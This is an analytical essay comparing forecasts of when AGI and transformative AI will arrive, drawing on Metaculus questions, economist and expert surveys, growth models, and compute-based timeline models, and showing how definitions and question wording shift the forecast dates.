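Conversely, AI that designs chips, drugs and power stations far better than people might transform the economy and still fail the Turing test. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a forum post about a forecasting tournament, notes that TAI could consist of systems that complement people on some tasks, whereas human-level AI has to outperform them on all tasks. TAI also doesn't have to be a single unified system.

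Measured growth is a separate event from both the arrival of TAI and the passing of the AGI tests. A year of 30% growth caused by AI would show that TAI existed, but TAI doesn't guarantee such a year. Passing the AGI tests doesn't logically imply growth, whether potential or measured, or follow from it.

All three events could still happen in the same year. General reasoning and good control of robots would help a system pass the tests and would also be worth a lot of money, so the dates should be correlated.

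### What Metaculus forecasters expect

Matthew Barnett's Metaculus question 3477, *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), is about whether world GDP will grow by at least 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI arrives. The 58% figure comes from 174 forecasters and had barely changed since 2024, when the median was 57% and the mean was 51.7%. The lower mean suggests that a minority thought such growth very unlikely. Barnett opened the question seven months before the strong AGI question existed, so "human-level" can't originally have meant passing that question's tests.

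Another Metaculus question, *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), number 7018, is about the gap between AGI and the first year in which world GDP is 25% higher than in every previous year. In July 2026 the median forecast was 3.35 years. The title doesn't make clear whether a positive number means that AGI or the growth comes first, but it almost certainly means AGI. In October 2025 the upper quartile was 13.7 years, and AGI was expected in 2033. If a positive number meant that the growth came first, that quartile would put the growth in about 2019, which had already passed without it.

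The lower quartile was −1.59 years, so forecasters gave more than a one-in-four chance that the growth would come before AGI, presumably because of AI that fell short of AGI.

These two questions suggest that explosive growth would usually follow AGI fairly quickly. Other Metaculus forecasts point to much slower growth:

- In mid-2026 the median for world growth five years after AGI was 7.41% a year, with an upper quartile of 11.6%. A year earlier, *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual GDP growth?* (2024) had stood at 9.45%, with an upper quartile of 23.3%.
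- The median for the fastest single year of this century is 11.3% in *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be*. The upper quartile is 28.9%, which leaves less than a one-in-four chance of a 30% year. If AGI this century is nearly certain and growth follows in 58% of cases, the chance should be over a half.
- In October 2025 the median date for the first year of 30% growth was January 2055, more than 21 years after the strong AGI median at the time.

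Different people answered these questions, and some of the groups were small, with only 35 people having forecast growth five years after AGI. Some forecasters on question 7018 may also have assumed that the growth would happen eventually, because no number of years could describe growth that never happens.

The dates also don't depend much on the growth threshold. The median forecast in *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) is December 2052, only about two years before the January 2055 date for 30% growth. These forecasters seem to think that growth will either stay roughly as it is or explode. If so, lowering Cotra's threshold would hardly change the date, though only 36 people had forecast the 6% question.

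### What economists expect from very capable AI

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the general public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast US growth first unconditionally, then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

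In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can shorten years of research to months or days, outdo every freelance software engineer and paralegal, and write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%.

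AI like this should be able to pass the strong Metaculus list, and the cost condition rules out the $5,000-an-hour system. Even so, no group's median was close to transformative growth.

| Group | Growth in 2045–2049, all things considered | Growth in 2025–2029, rapid scenario | Growth in 2045–2049, rapid scenario | Median 10th to 90th percentile for 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
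| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

US growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, so the economists' figure of 3.5% would be strong by historical standards but not unprecedented. An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in 20 years, and one growing at 30% doubles in less than three.

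The survey has some weaknesses as evidence about TAI. It covers US output, not world output, and a boom confined to the 2030s would fall between the two periods in the table. The forecasting page displayed historical growth prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pulled answers towards past growth rates. They invited 4,866 experts, of whom 147 finished. Reweighting the economists for experience and region made little difference, but people with unusual views may still have been more or less likely to take part.

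Karger and colleagues also broke down the variance in economists' growth forecasts. For growth to 2030, about 84% came from each person's own uncertainty, 16.1% from different expectations about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% from different views on how likely rapid progress was. For 2045–2049, differences over growth within a scenario accounted for 19.4% and differences over the likelihood of rapid progress for 0.3%. They concluded that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy and much less about whether it will arrive, the opposite of what Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025.

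The calculation somewhat overstates the difference because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios, and so counts disagreement about which of those is likelier as disagreement about economic effects. This error is probably small, since the economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 percentage points. A bigger worry is that people may imagine different AI when they read the word "rapid". Karger and colleagues found fairly consistent interpretations in the written answers, most of which described faster progress on cognitive work than on robots.

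If they are right, two economists could agree on an AGI date and still give TAI dates that are decades apart. The gap would come from their different beliefs about growth, which matter only because AGI and TAI are defined differently.

### Why growth models predict an explosion

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers at Epoch AI, used economists' models of long-run growth to reach a very different conclusion. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its highest previous level. They reason that investment can build more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. If AI can replace workers, investment can expand the workforce too.

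Their first argument is about research. In a simplified economy, output is

$$Y = A K^{\beta},$$

where $A$ is the level of technology and $K$ is everything that investment can increase, including AI workers. More output pays for more AI researchers, who improve the technology, which raises output again. Growth keeps accelerating if $\beta$ plus the return to research effort exceeds 1. An estimate for the US economy puts that return at 0.32, already allowing for the fact that ideas get harder to find. So $\beta$ only has to exceed 0.68, which means that doubling all the inputs has to raise output by just over 60%.

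Their second argument needs no technological progress at all. They estimate that the computing hardware for one digital worker would cost about $15,000, if the human brain performs $10^{15}$ operations per second and software can match its efficiency. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if

$$\text{cost per worker} \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000,$$

where $s$ is the share of output that people save and invest. At $15,000, $s$ has to be about 20%, which is ordinary for a rich country. If the brain performs $10^{16}$ operations instead, a digital worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. Chip prices that halve every two and a half years would make up for that factor of ten in a little over eight years. The estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies, which matters a great deal for physical work.

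The third argument is about a one-off jump. Suppose a fraction $f$ of tasks resists automation and AI supplies practically unlimited labour for the rest. People can then concentrate on the remaining tasks, and output rises by a factor of

$$f^{(1-\rho)/\rho}.$$

The parameter $\rho$ describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The more negative it is, the worse the bottlenecks. If 10% of tasks remain and $\rho = -1$, output rises a hundredfold. That means growth of 30% a year if the rise takes about 17 years, but only 12% a year if it takes 40. If 25% of tasks remain and $\rho = -2$, output rises only eightfold, and growth averages 30% a year only if the rise happens within eight years.

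Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by the end of this century. Karger and colleagues cite this as a 50% chance of explosive growth if the AI exists, but the estimate covers both events together. If the chance of such AI by 2100 is 80%, a 50% chance of both implies a 62.5% chance that growth follows, which is close to the Metaculus figure.

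### Adoption, bottlenecks and automated research

Economists in the survey most often gave slow adoption as the reason for modest growth. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to have much effect on productivity. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected generative AI to assist with only 24% of American work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that replacing labour would be worth far more than any of those inventions, so firms and governments would have much stronger reasons to hurry. They also argue that a delay doesn't necessarily spread the growth out evenly. The last tasks to be automated hold back the rest, so even if AI takes over a steady 1% of tasks each year, most of the growth comes near the end. Economists can fairly answer that electricity was also enormously valuable, yet factories needed decades to reorganise around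 it.

This dispute matters a lot for measured growth but much less for whether TAI has arrived under Cotra's definition, which ignores delays in adopting software that would already be profitable.

Bottlenecks limit growth even when everyone uses AI as much as is profitable. If AI made legal advice almost free but building a house took as many people as before, legal advice would become a tiny part of the economy and housing would hold back overall growth. The economists in the survey also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centres.

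Erdil and Besiroglu reply that output could grow by a factor of more than 50 before energy or land ran out, because the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy that people use, and cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Their reply about physical capital seems the weakest. Capital would have to grow by about 30% a year, while China's economy, their example of very fast growth, grew by about 10% a year for long periods and 15% in its best years. They think AI could help to double that best rate, but no economy has come close to 30%.

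They call regulation, scarce inputs and slow automation each "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth, but the chance that at least one of them does is higher than the chance for any single one. If three independent obstacles each had a 20% chance of preventing it, the chance that at least one would is 49%. The real obstacles overlap, so the combined chance should be lower, but this helps explain how they can reject each objection and still end up near even odds of explosive growth.

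The sceptics' main point about automated research is that new ideas are getting harder to find. The estimate of 0.32 already accounts for that, and the argument from digital workers doesn't depend on new ideas. But Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth would be significantly harder if AI couldn't speed up research, because people would have to want far more of the existing goods and services.

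The growth models describe AI that can replace workers in nearly every task, and passing the Metaculus tests is poor evidence that a system can do this. Building one model car shows very little about what share of physical work a robot could do, and neither list includes a test of research ability. The bottleneck objection is therefore strongest for a system that has only just passed the tests.

For the AI in the rapid scenario, though, 3.5% looks low. In the digital-worker model, doubling the effective workforce multiplies output by $2^{0.7}$, an increase of about 62%, even with no extra capital. The doubling would require 165 million digital workers, or about $2.5 trillion of hardware at the price above. If it took ten years, it would add almost five percentage points a year to American growth, raising it from 2.5% to above 7%. That is close to the Metaculus median for world growth five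 years after AGI, but less than half of what Cotra's definition requires, so AI could double the workforce in a decade and still not be transformative by that definition.

### From an AGI date to a TAI date

If growth can only follow AGI, and follows it immediately or not at all, then

$$P(\text{TAI by year } t) = c \times P(\text{AGI by year } t),$$

where $c$ is the chance that AGI leads to transformative growth. With $c = 0.57$, TAI doesn't reach 50% until AGI reaches $0.5/0.57$, or 88%. With the newer figure of 58%, AGI has to reach 86%.

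In October 2025 the strong AGI forecast had a median of June 2033 and an upper quartile of June 2045, meaning a 75% chance of AGI by then. The TAI median is therefore later than June 2045, more than twelve years after the AGI median, even if TAI would follow AGI immediately.

To get a date, we have to extend the forecast beyond its upper quartile. The October quartiles almost exactly fit a lognormal distribution of the waiting time. The table uses that distribution for October and a similar one for the newest forecast, whose median is November 2030 and whose upper quartile is October 2036.

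| Chance that growth follows AGI | Chance of AGI needed | TAI median from the October 2025 forecast | TAI median from the newest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2033 | 2030 |
| 75% | 67% | about 2039 | about 2034 |
| 58% | 86% | about 2061 | about 2044 |
| 51.7% | 97% | after 2100 | 2070s |
| Below 50% | Impossible | None | None |

The dates in the lower rows depend on a tail of the distribution that few forecasters have probably thought about carefully. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact curve. When $c$ is close to 50%, small changes in it move the TAI date by decades, and below 50% there is no median date. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI exists. Someone with that view could be certain of AGI by 2030 and still think transformative growth probably won't happen this century.

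Some direct forecasts agree with the calculation. *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (Kiely 2020) requires average growth of about 19% a year, close to the bottom of Cotra's range. In October 2025 forecasters gave a 43% chance of such a doubling before 2050. Multiplying the 75% chance of AGI by June 2045 by 58% gives 43.5%. The median date for a year of 30% growth was January 2055 in October 2025 and, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki, October 2059 in February 2026. Both are fairly close to 2061.

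One forecast implies a much lower chance of explosive growth. The economist Bryan Caplan has bet that there will be no year of 30% world growth before 2043, and in late 2024 the 37 forecasters on *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* gave him an 84.4% chance of winning, which leaves 15.6% for such growth. A few months later, forecasters gave strong AGI a 75% chance of arriving by April 2038. Multiplying that by 57% gives a 43% chance of explosive growth by the same date, if growth follows AGI without delay. Either the 37 forecasters expected AGI later than the larger crowd did, or they expected a long delay before growth. Question 3477 allows for a delay of up to 15 years, so assuming none makes the calculated date too early.

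Other simplifications make the date too late, at least for TAI as Cotra defined it. Question 3477 concerns measured growth, but Cotra's definition concerns potential growth, so AI could meet it even if slow adoption or bans prevented the growth. Suppose these explain 17 percentage points of the 42% of cases in which growth doesn't follow. The chance that AGI is transformative is then 75%, and the October date moves from about 2061 to about 2039.

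The formula also leaves out growth from AI that hasn't passed the tests, which forecasters on question 7018 considered quite possible. If there is a 10% chance that such AI has already caused transformative growth by a given date, the probability of AGI only has to reach 69% for the total probability of transformative growth to reach 50%, and the October date becomes about 2041. The 10% is an invented figure, used to illustrate how much the result depends on assuming that AGI must come first.

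The two inputs also come from different people with different events in mind. Only 174 people had forecast question 3477, compared with about 1,800 for the strong AGI question. Someone who imagines human-level AI as a replacement for every worker should give a higher chance of explosive growth than someone who imagines a system that has just passed the strong list's tests, such as assembling a model Ferrari. The right $c$ for the strong list is therefore probably lower than 58%, and could easily be below 50%.

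Metaculus forecasters have also forecast directly when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive. In mid-2025, the median forecast among 155 of them on *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) was June 2037, with quartiles of August 2029 and May 2059. That median was about five years after the strong AGI median at the time and thirteen years before October 2050, the date they then gave for 30% growth. By February 2026, the TAI median had moved to May 2040, and the date for 30% growth was more than nineteen years after that.

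## How far do dates move when the same people are asked about different definitions?

When the same forecasters predict when different versions of advanced AI will arrive, their dates can differ by three years or by more than fifty. Where the differences were largest, the wording of the questions or the form of the answers usually changed along with the definition. AI researchers have given dates 69 years apart for two nearly identical events, so a wide gap between dates is weak evidence that the events themselves are far apart.

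### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, other catastrophic risks or existential risk in general. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages and could win prizes for good written arguments. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2060, so the institute used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for accurately predicting other forecasters' answers.

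One question was about the date of "advanced AI", defined as a single unified system that passes four tests close to those on the Metaculus lists. Montezuma's Revenge comes from the weak list, and conversation, question answering and programming come from the strong one. The definition leaves out the strong list's model car test.

Between November 2022 and February 2023, many of the participants also answered a follow-up survey with two broader definitions. AGI meant that cheap AI systems were "fully substitutable for human labor", or that AI had caused an equally profound transformation. TAI meant a year in which world output was more than 15% above its previous peak, a lower threshold than Cotra's 20–30%.

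| Group | Advanced AI, median and 90% interval | AGI by 2070 | TAI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 (2035–2120) | 13% | 3.8% |
| All experts | 2046 (2029–2097) | 25% | 16% |
| AI experts only | 2046 (2029–2100) | 20% | 15% |

The superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, but gave AGI only a 13% chance of existing by 2070. A lognormal curve through their median and upper limit gives advanced AI about a 66% chance by 2070. The same calculation for the experts gives advanced AI an 84% chance by 2070, compared with the 25% they gave AGI.

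If we assume that uncertainty about AGI has the same proportional spread as uncertainty about advanced AI, those AGI percentages imply a median date of about 2114 for the superforecasters and about 2099 for the experts. Each is a little over 50 years later than the same group's date for advanced AI.

TAI has no comparable date. The superforecasters gave a 3% chance of 15% growth by 2100, so most of them did not expect it this century. If such growth requires AGI, their answers imply that it follows AGI in about 29% of cases ($3.8/13$), compared with 64% for all experts and 75% for the AI experts. These ratios of medians only approximate conditional probabilities, but the groups clearly disagree about growth as well as about AGI. Their records give little reason to prefer either group, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion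 Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

### What else changed between the two rounds

Participants in the follow-up survey had no incentives for accuracy and did not work in teams. They also only partly overlapped with the people who had forecast a date for advanced AI. Just 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts had given that date, while 78 superforecasters and 59 experts gave a probability for AGI.

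OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, near the start of the follow-up period. The release should have made people expect AGI sooner, so it can't explain why their follow-up answers were so much less aggressive, and it may even have narrowed the gap.

Participants in both rounds were asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, so this question works as a partial control. The superforecasters' median probability was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the follow-up, so the new setting hardly affected their view of growth. The experts' median fell from 16.9% to 10%, but only ten of them had answered in the tournament, compared with 58 in the follow-up.

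Hadshar and the institute also found inconsistent answers. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, that is, by the end of 2072. Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can't explain these gaps, but some people may tick "agree" for something they consider less than 50% likely.

The answers about growth are harder to reconcile. The superforecasters gave TAI by 2070 a slightly higher chance than 15% growth by 2100, although TAI was defined as that growth and the second question allowed 30 more years. The experts' medians were 16% for TAI by 2070 and 10% for 15% growth by 2100. The AI experts' medians were 15% and 5%. Calling the event "transformative AI" seems to have made it sound more likely.

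The tournament includes a comparison without most of these problems. Participants gave the probability that, by a given year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI existed. The superforecasters' medians were 20.5% for 2050 and 74.8% for 2100, and the experts' were 45.5% and 85%. Interpolating between these medians gives a 50% chance in the 2070s for the superforecasters and between 2053 and 2056 for the experts. These dates are 11 to 18 years after the superforecasters' date for advanced AI and 7 to 10 years after the experts'. Both gaps are far smaller than the 50-year gap in the follow-up survey.

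The date for advanced AI also includes some delay that has little to do with capability. One team thought probably nobody would build a system with exactly these four abilities. The tests might therefore not be passed until there was a far more capable system, and its makers might not bother with Montezuma's Revenge. Another team worried that researchers would move on to a different game. Forecasters who reasoned this way would have given a later date than for the abilities alone, which narrows the gap between the dates for advanced AI and AGI.

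### The weak and strong lists over four years

The two Metaculus questions have a longer record. The table shows how long after each reading the median forecast date fell, using the middle of the year or month where Metaculus gave no exact day.

| Reading | Wait for weak AGI | Wait for strong AGI | Gap | Strong wait ÷ weak wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 5.7 years | 17.7 years | 12 years | 3.1 |
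| January–February 2025 | 1.9 years | 5.1 years | 3.3 years | 2.7 |
| October 2025 | 2.0 years | 7.6 years | 5.7 years | 3.9 |
| June 2026 | 2.0 years | 6.6 years | 4.6 years | 3.3 |
| July–October 2026 | 0.9–1.1 years | 4.0–4.3 years | 3.2 years | 3.9–4.7 |

The gap in years between the weak and strong tests shrank by almost three quarters, but forecasts have always put the strong tests roughly three to five times as far away as the weak ones. A harder definition therefore acts more like a multiplier on the wait than a fixed delay. In the compute-based models, too, faster progress shortens the delay from a harder milestone. A gap measured in 2022 is probably too large to apply to forecasts made in 2026.

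The gap also depends on the percentile. In the newest Metaculus reading, the lower quartiles were a year and a half apart and the upper quartiles about seven years apart, compared with about 2.4 and 9.2 years in June 2026. People who expect fast progress think a robot will come soon after the chatbot, but in slower scenarios the extra tests can take most of a decade.

It is unclear how many people had forecast both questions, and someone who had may have updated the two forecasts months apart.

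Forecasters also don't seem to treat the two lists as steps on one path. Adding the crowd's 28-month wait between weak AGI and superintelligence to the weak AGI median gives January 2030, ten months before the strong AGI median. Medians don't add exactly, and with such long tails the real median for superintelligence would be somewhat later than the sum, but still close to the strong AGI date. Read literally, this means that building a model Ferrari and passing a long Turing test take about as long as reaching superintelligence. However, only 357 people had forecast the superintelligence question, so they may be more optimistic than the rest.

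### One panel, two milestones

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), reports its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts for two quite different milestones, all made between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

The easier milestone was an AI model that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The experts' median date was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028. The harder milestone, AGI, was a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost at most five times as much as human labour, and more than half of the panel had to agree that it existed. The experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

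The gap is therefore about 20 years for both groups, even without any robots. It is larger after accounting for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The AGI dates assume that the panel agrees AGI exists before 2100, and both groups gave that an 80% chance. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts' conditional chance was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their overall median is about 2057, about 27 years after the software milestone.

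Since the panel and the period are the same, differences in information can't explain much of the gap. But the gap still combines several effects, because the panel had to allow for the harder work, the limit on cost, and the time its own members might take to agree. A footnote in the institute's post also defines AGI more strictly, as outperforming "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". A forecaster with that standard in mind would presumably give a later date.

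### Every task or every job

The most striking gap comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. They used two definitions:

- High-level machine intelligence is when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
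- Full automation of labour is when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

In both cases, they told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore jobs, such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

| Survey | All tasks, 50% chance | All occupations, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
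| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap first appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 answers of 352 researchers. It has persisted even though the respondents changed and their dates shifted substantially.

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can also do every job. The occupations date should therefore be about the same as the tasks date or earlier, but it is 69 years later. Different people gave the two dates, with 1,714 respondents answering about tasks and 774 about occupations. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, though, so the two groups should have held similar views.

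They don't know what caused the gap, but suggest several possibilities. One is that only the tasks question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". That assumption seems unlikely to explain most of the gap. The tasks forecast reached 80% in 2110. For the same people to give only 50% in 2116 on the other question, which lacked the assumption, they would need to expect a lasting disruption with a probability of nearly 40%.

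Another possibility is that the earlier questions changed how people thought about full automation. Before estimating when it would happen, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought about which job is hardest to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task".

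Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Their own examples are weak evidence against this, since the largest group of suggestions for the last occupation was computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Finally, some people may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and imagined a world in which nobody has a job.

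That last explanation fits a finding in Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* For 2080 and 2100, many respondents put the probability of full automation of labour near zero, and many others put it near 100%. Answers about tasks were less sharply divided. The median of 2116 may therefore be an average of two groups, one of which read the question as being about something that won't happen.

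Adamczewski treats the task and occupation questions as two wordings of one question and pools the answers, which gives a median of 2073. Pooling avoids choosing whichever date suits an argument. Six of the seven articles he found citing either result gave only the earlier date. But if the wording alone can shift the answer by decades, the pooled date depends on each version's share of the answers, and Adamczewski weighted the two equally.

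No newer round seems to be available. Grace wrote in July 2025, in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon". But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April, still treats 2047 as the latest median from a large expert survey.

### How much of these gaps comes from the definitions?

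Grace and colleagues also found that the wording of a question changed the dates even when the definition stayed the same. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each milestone, while the rest gave probabilities for fixed years. For high-level machine intelligence, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. In their 2025 journal version, they report that the fixed-years format also led to later dates in 2016 and 2022.

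This matters for the 2022 tournament because its participants gave dates for advanced AI but probabilities for AGI. If the change of format also doubled their waits, the superforecasters' date for advanced AI would move from 2060 to 2097, 17 years before the estimated AGI date of 2114. The experts' date would move to 2069, leaving a gap of 30 years. The Bostrom question also used fixed years, and its gap would disappear under the same assumption. Superforecasters are used to probabilities and may be less sensitive to the format, so this correction is probably too large for them.

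Small probabilities can be even more sensitive to how a question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes an earlier survey in which the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X" and were shown some reference probabilities, the estimate was 750,000 times lower, or about one in 15 million. This is a reason to distrust the difference between a 3.8% chance of TAI and, say, a 1% or 10% chance, although the survey wasn't about AI dates.

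Excluding the AI Impacts pair, whose true gap should be about zero, the gaps between definitions range from about 3 years to a little over 50, or to about 30 with the format correction. These are best read as upper estimates, because each gap also reflects everything else that differed between the questions, and the known wording effects mostly push the harder event later. Respondents were asked about full automation after thinking of difficult jobs, and the AGI question used fixed years. The word "weakly" in one of the Metaculus titles may have had a similar effect. ChatGPT and the label "transformative AI" had the opposite effect, so the estimates aren't strict limits.

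The upper end should also be lower for forecasts made now. In the tournament and its follow-up, superforecasters put AGI about 2.5 times as far away as advanced AI, and experts put it about 3.3 times as far away. If those ratios still hold, someone who expects an AI to pass a list of tests in four years would expect AI that can fully replace human labour about six to nine years later, rather than fifty.

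## How far apart are dates when the definition is the same?

In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil gave median forecasts of 4, 13 and 40 years for the same event. That 36-year spread is wider than the 20-year gap between the biological anchors forecast and the newest strong AGI forecast. In most other comparisons where the definition is the same or nearly the same, the gap is 20 to 40 years.

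### Three forecasters and one question

In *AI Timelines*, Habryka brought together Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, and Erdil, then at Epoch AI, for a three-hour written discussion. All three forecast the same event: AI that could replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Their medians correspond to about 2027 for Kokotajlo, 2036 for Cotra and 2063 for Erdil.

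Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from Cotra's compute-based approach, as extended by Davidson, but Kokotajlo put the compute requirement a few orders of magnitude lower. He had become less keen on comparisons with the brain, and he thought AI could learn long tasks mostly by training on short ones. In his example, a developer trains a model on 100 trillion short predictions plus at most 100 million tasks that each last a million seconds, or about twelve days. If each prediction covers one second, each part takes $10^{14}$ subjective seconds, so the long tasks only double the total. If each of the 100 trillion predictions had to cover a million seconds instead, training would take half a million times as much compute.

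The nine years between the two medians correspond to about 3.5 orders of magnitude at the pace in Cotra's 2020 model, which is 0.39 orders of magnitude a year. This fits Kokotajlo's "a few".

By 2023 Cotra largely agreed about training on short tasks. Her date was later partly because models were still poor at learning new skills from a few examples and behaved erratically on unusual inputs. She thought developers could work around both problems, but only with larger models and a lot of tedious engineering. She had also been wrong about products, expecting in 2021 the ones that arrived in 2023. Kokotajlo admitted to a similar mistake, but thought it justified pushing the forecast back by only a few years.

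The supply of chips probably made their disagreement larger. In 2023 developers could still increase training compute quickly by buying more existing chips, but within a few years they would have to wait for the industry to build more factories. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would more likely arrive before that point, and Cotra thought it would more likely arrive after. If transformative AI requires slightly more compute than the existing supply can provide, the forecast date is much later than if it requires slightly less. Habryka guessed that this and the dispute about products explained some, but not most, of the gap between them.

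Erdil's date reflected his doubt about the method. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think Davidson's model had captured all or most of the relevant considerations. He would have roughly agreed with Cotra if he had trusted the model completely, but he saw no other clear path to AGI if it was wrong in important ways.

Suppose the half of Erdil's probability that follows the model gives an 85% chance of the event within 40 years. For his overall median to be 40 years, the other half can give only 15%:

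$$0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.5.$$

The 85% is my assumption, not Erdil's figure, but the actual figure must be similar. Doubt about the method can raise an estimate from 13 years to 40, even when the definition and the model's inputs stay the same.

Even with a shared question, Kokotajlo and Cotra weren't forecasting exactly the same thing. Kokotajlo assumed that governments and companies would slow progress by no more than a year, while Cotra allowed some chance of much longer delays from regulation and other causes. Cotra also suspected that Kokotajlo generally preferred to focus on a weaker endpoint, but she thought the shared question removed most, though perhaps not all, of that effect.

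Kokotajlo's date of 2027 is still possible. The newest forecast from the AI Futures Project, where he now works, puts Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a more demanding milestone, at around the end of 2027. In between, however, his view changed. At the end of 2025, his median for even the much narrower Automated Coder was late 2029, the project reported.

### One model with other people's inputs

Compute-based forecasts have a history of large revisions. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec, a pioneer of the method, predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 changed the date to 2040. In the 2023 discussion, Cotra thought Moravec's first forecast was looking very good, because few other early methods had come close to predicting when AI would become interesting. Erdil replied that if AGI arrived in 2037, Moravec would have been wrong by a factor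 of about two, since the wait from 1988 would be 49 years instead of 22.

A more controlled test is to keep a model's milestone and change only its inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute could do this because its 2022 tournament included questions about the price of computing, spending on the largest training run and the efficiency of algorithms. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and left the compute requirement unchanged.

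| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | $3.8 \times 10^{18}$ in 2025 | $7 \times 10^{17}$ in 2024 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2 years until 2040, then longer | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to double in efficiency | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

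Growth in spending made the most difference. If we extend the figures in the table to 2040, the largest training run costs about $180 billion on Cotra's assumptions and about $130 million on the superforecasters'.

With the superforecasters' inputs, the chance that someone could afford the necessary compute by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. The institute's posts give different figures for the new median, about 2080 in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* and about 2090 in the post on the model's inputs. The model gives a 35% chance by 2070 and 60% by 2100. A straight line between those points reaches 50% in 2088, so 2090 seems closer.

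Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, repeated the exercise with Epoch AI's model.

| Model | Source of the inputs | Chance by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Cotra | 46% | about 2050 |
| Biological anchors | Superforecasters | 20% | about 2080–2090 |
| Direct Approach | Epoch AI's defaults | 70% | 2036 |
| Direct Approach | Tournament experts | 49% | 2052 |
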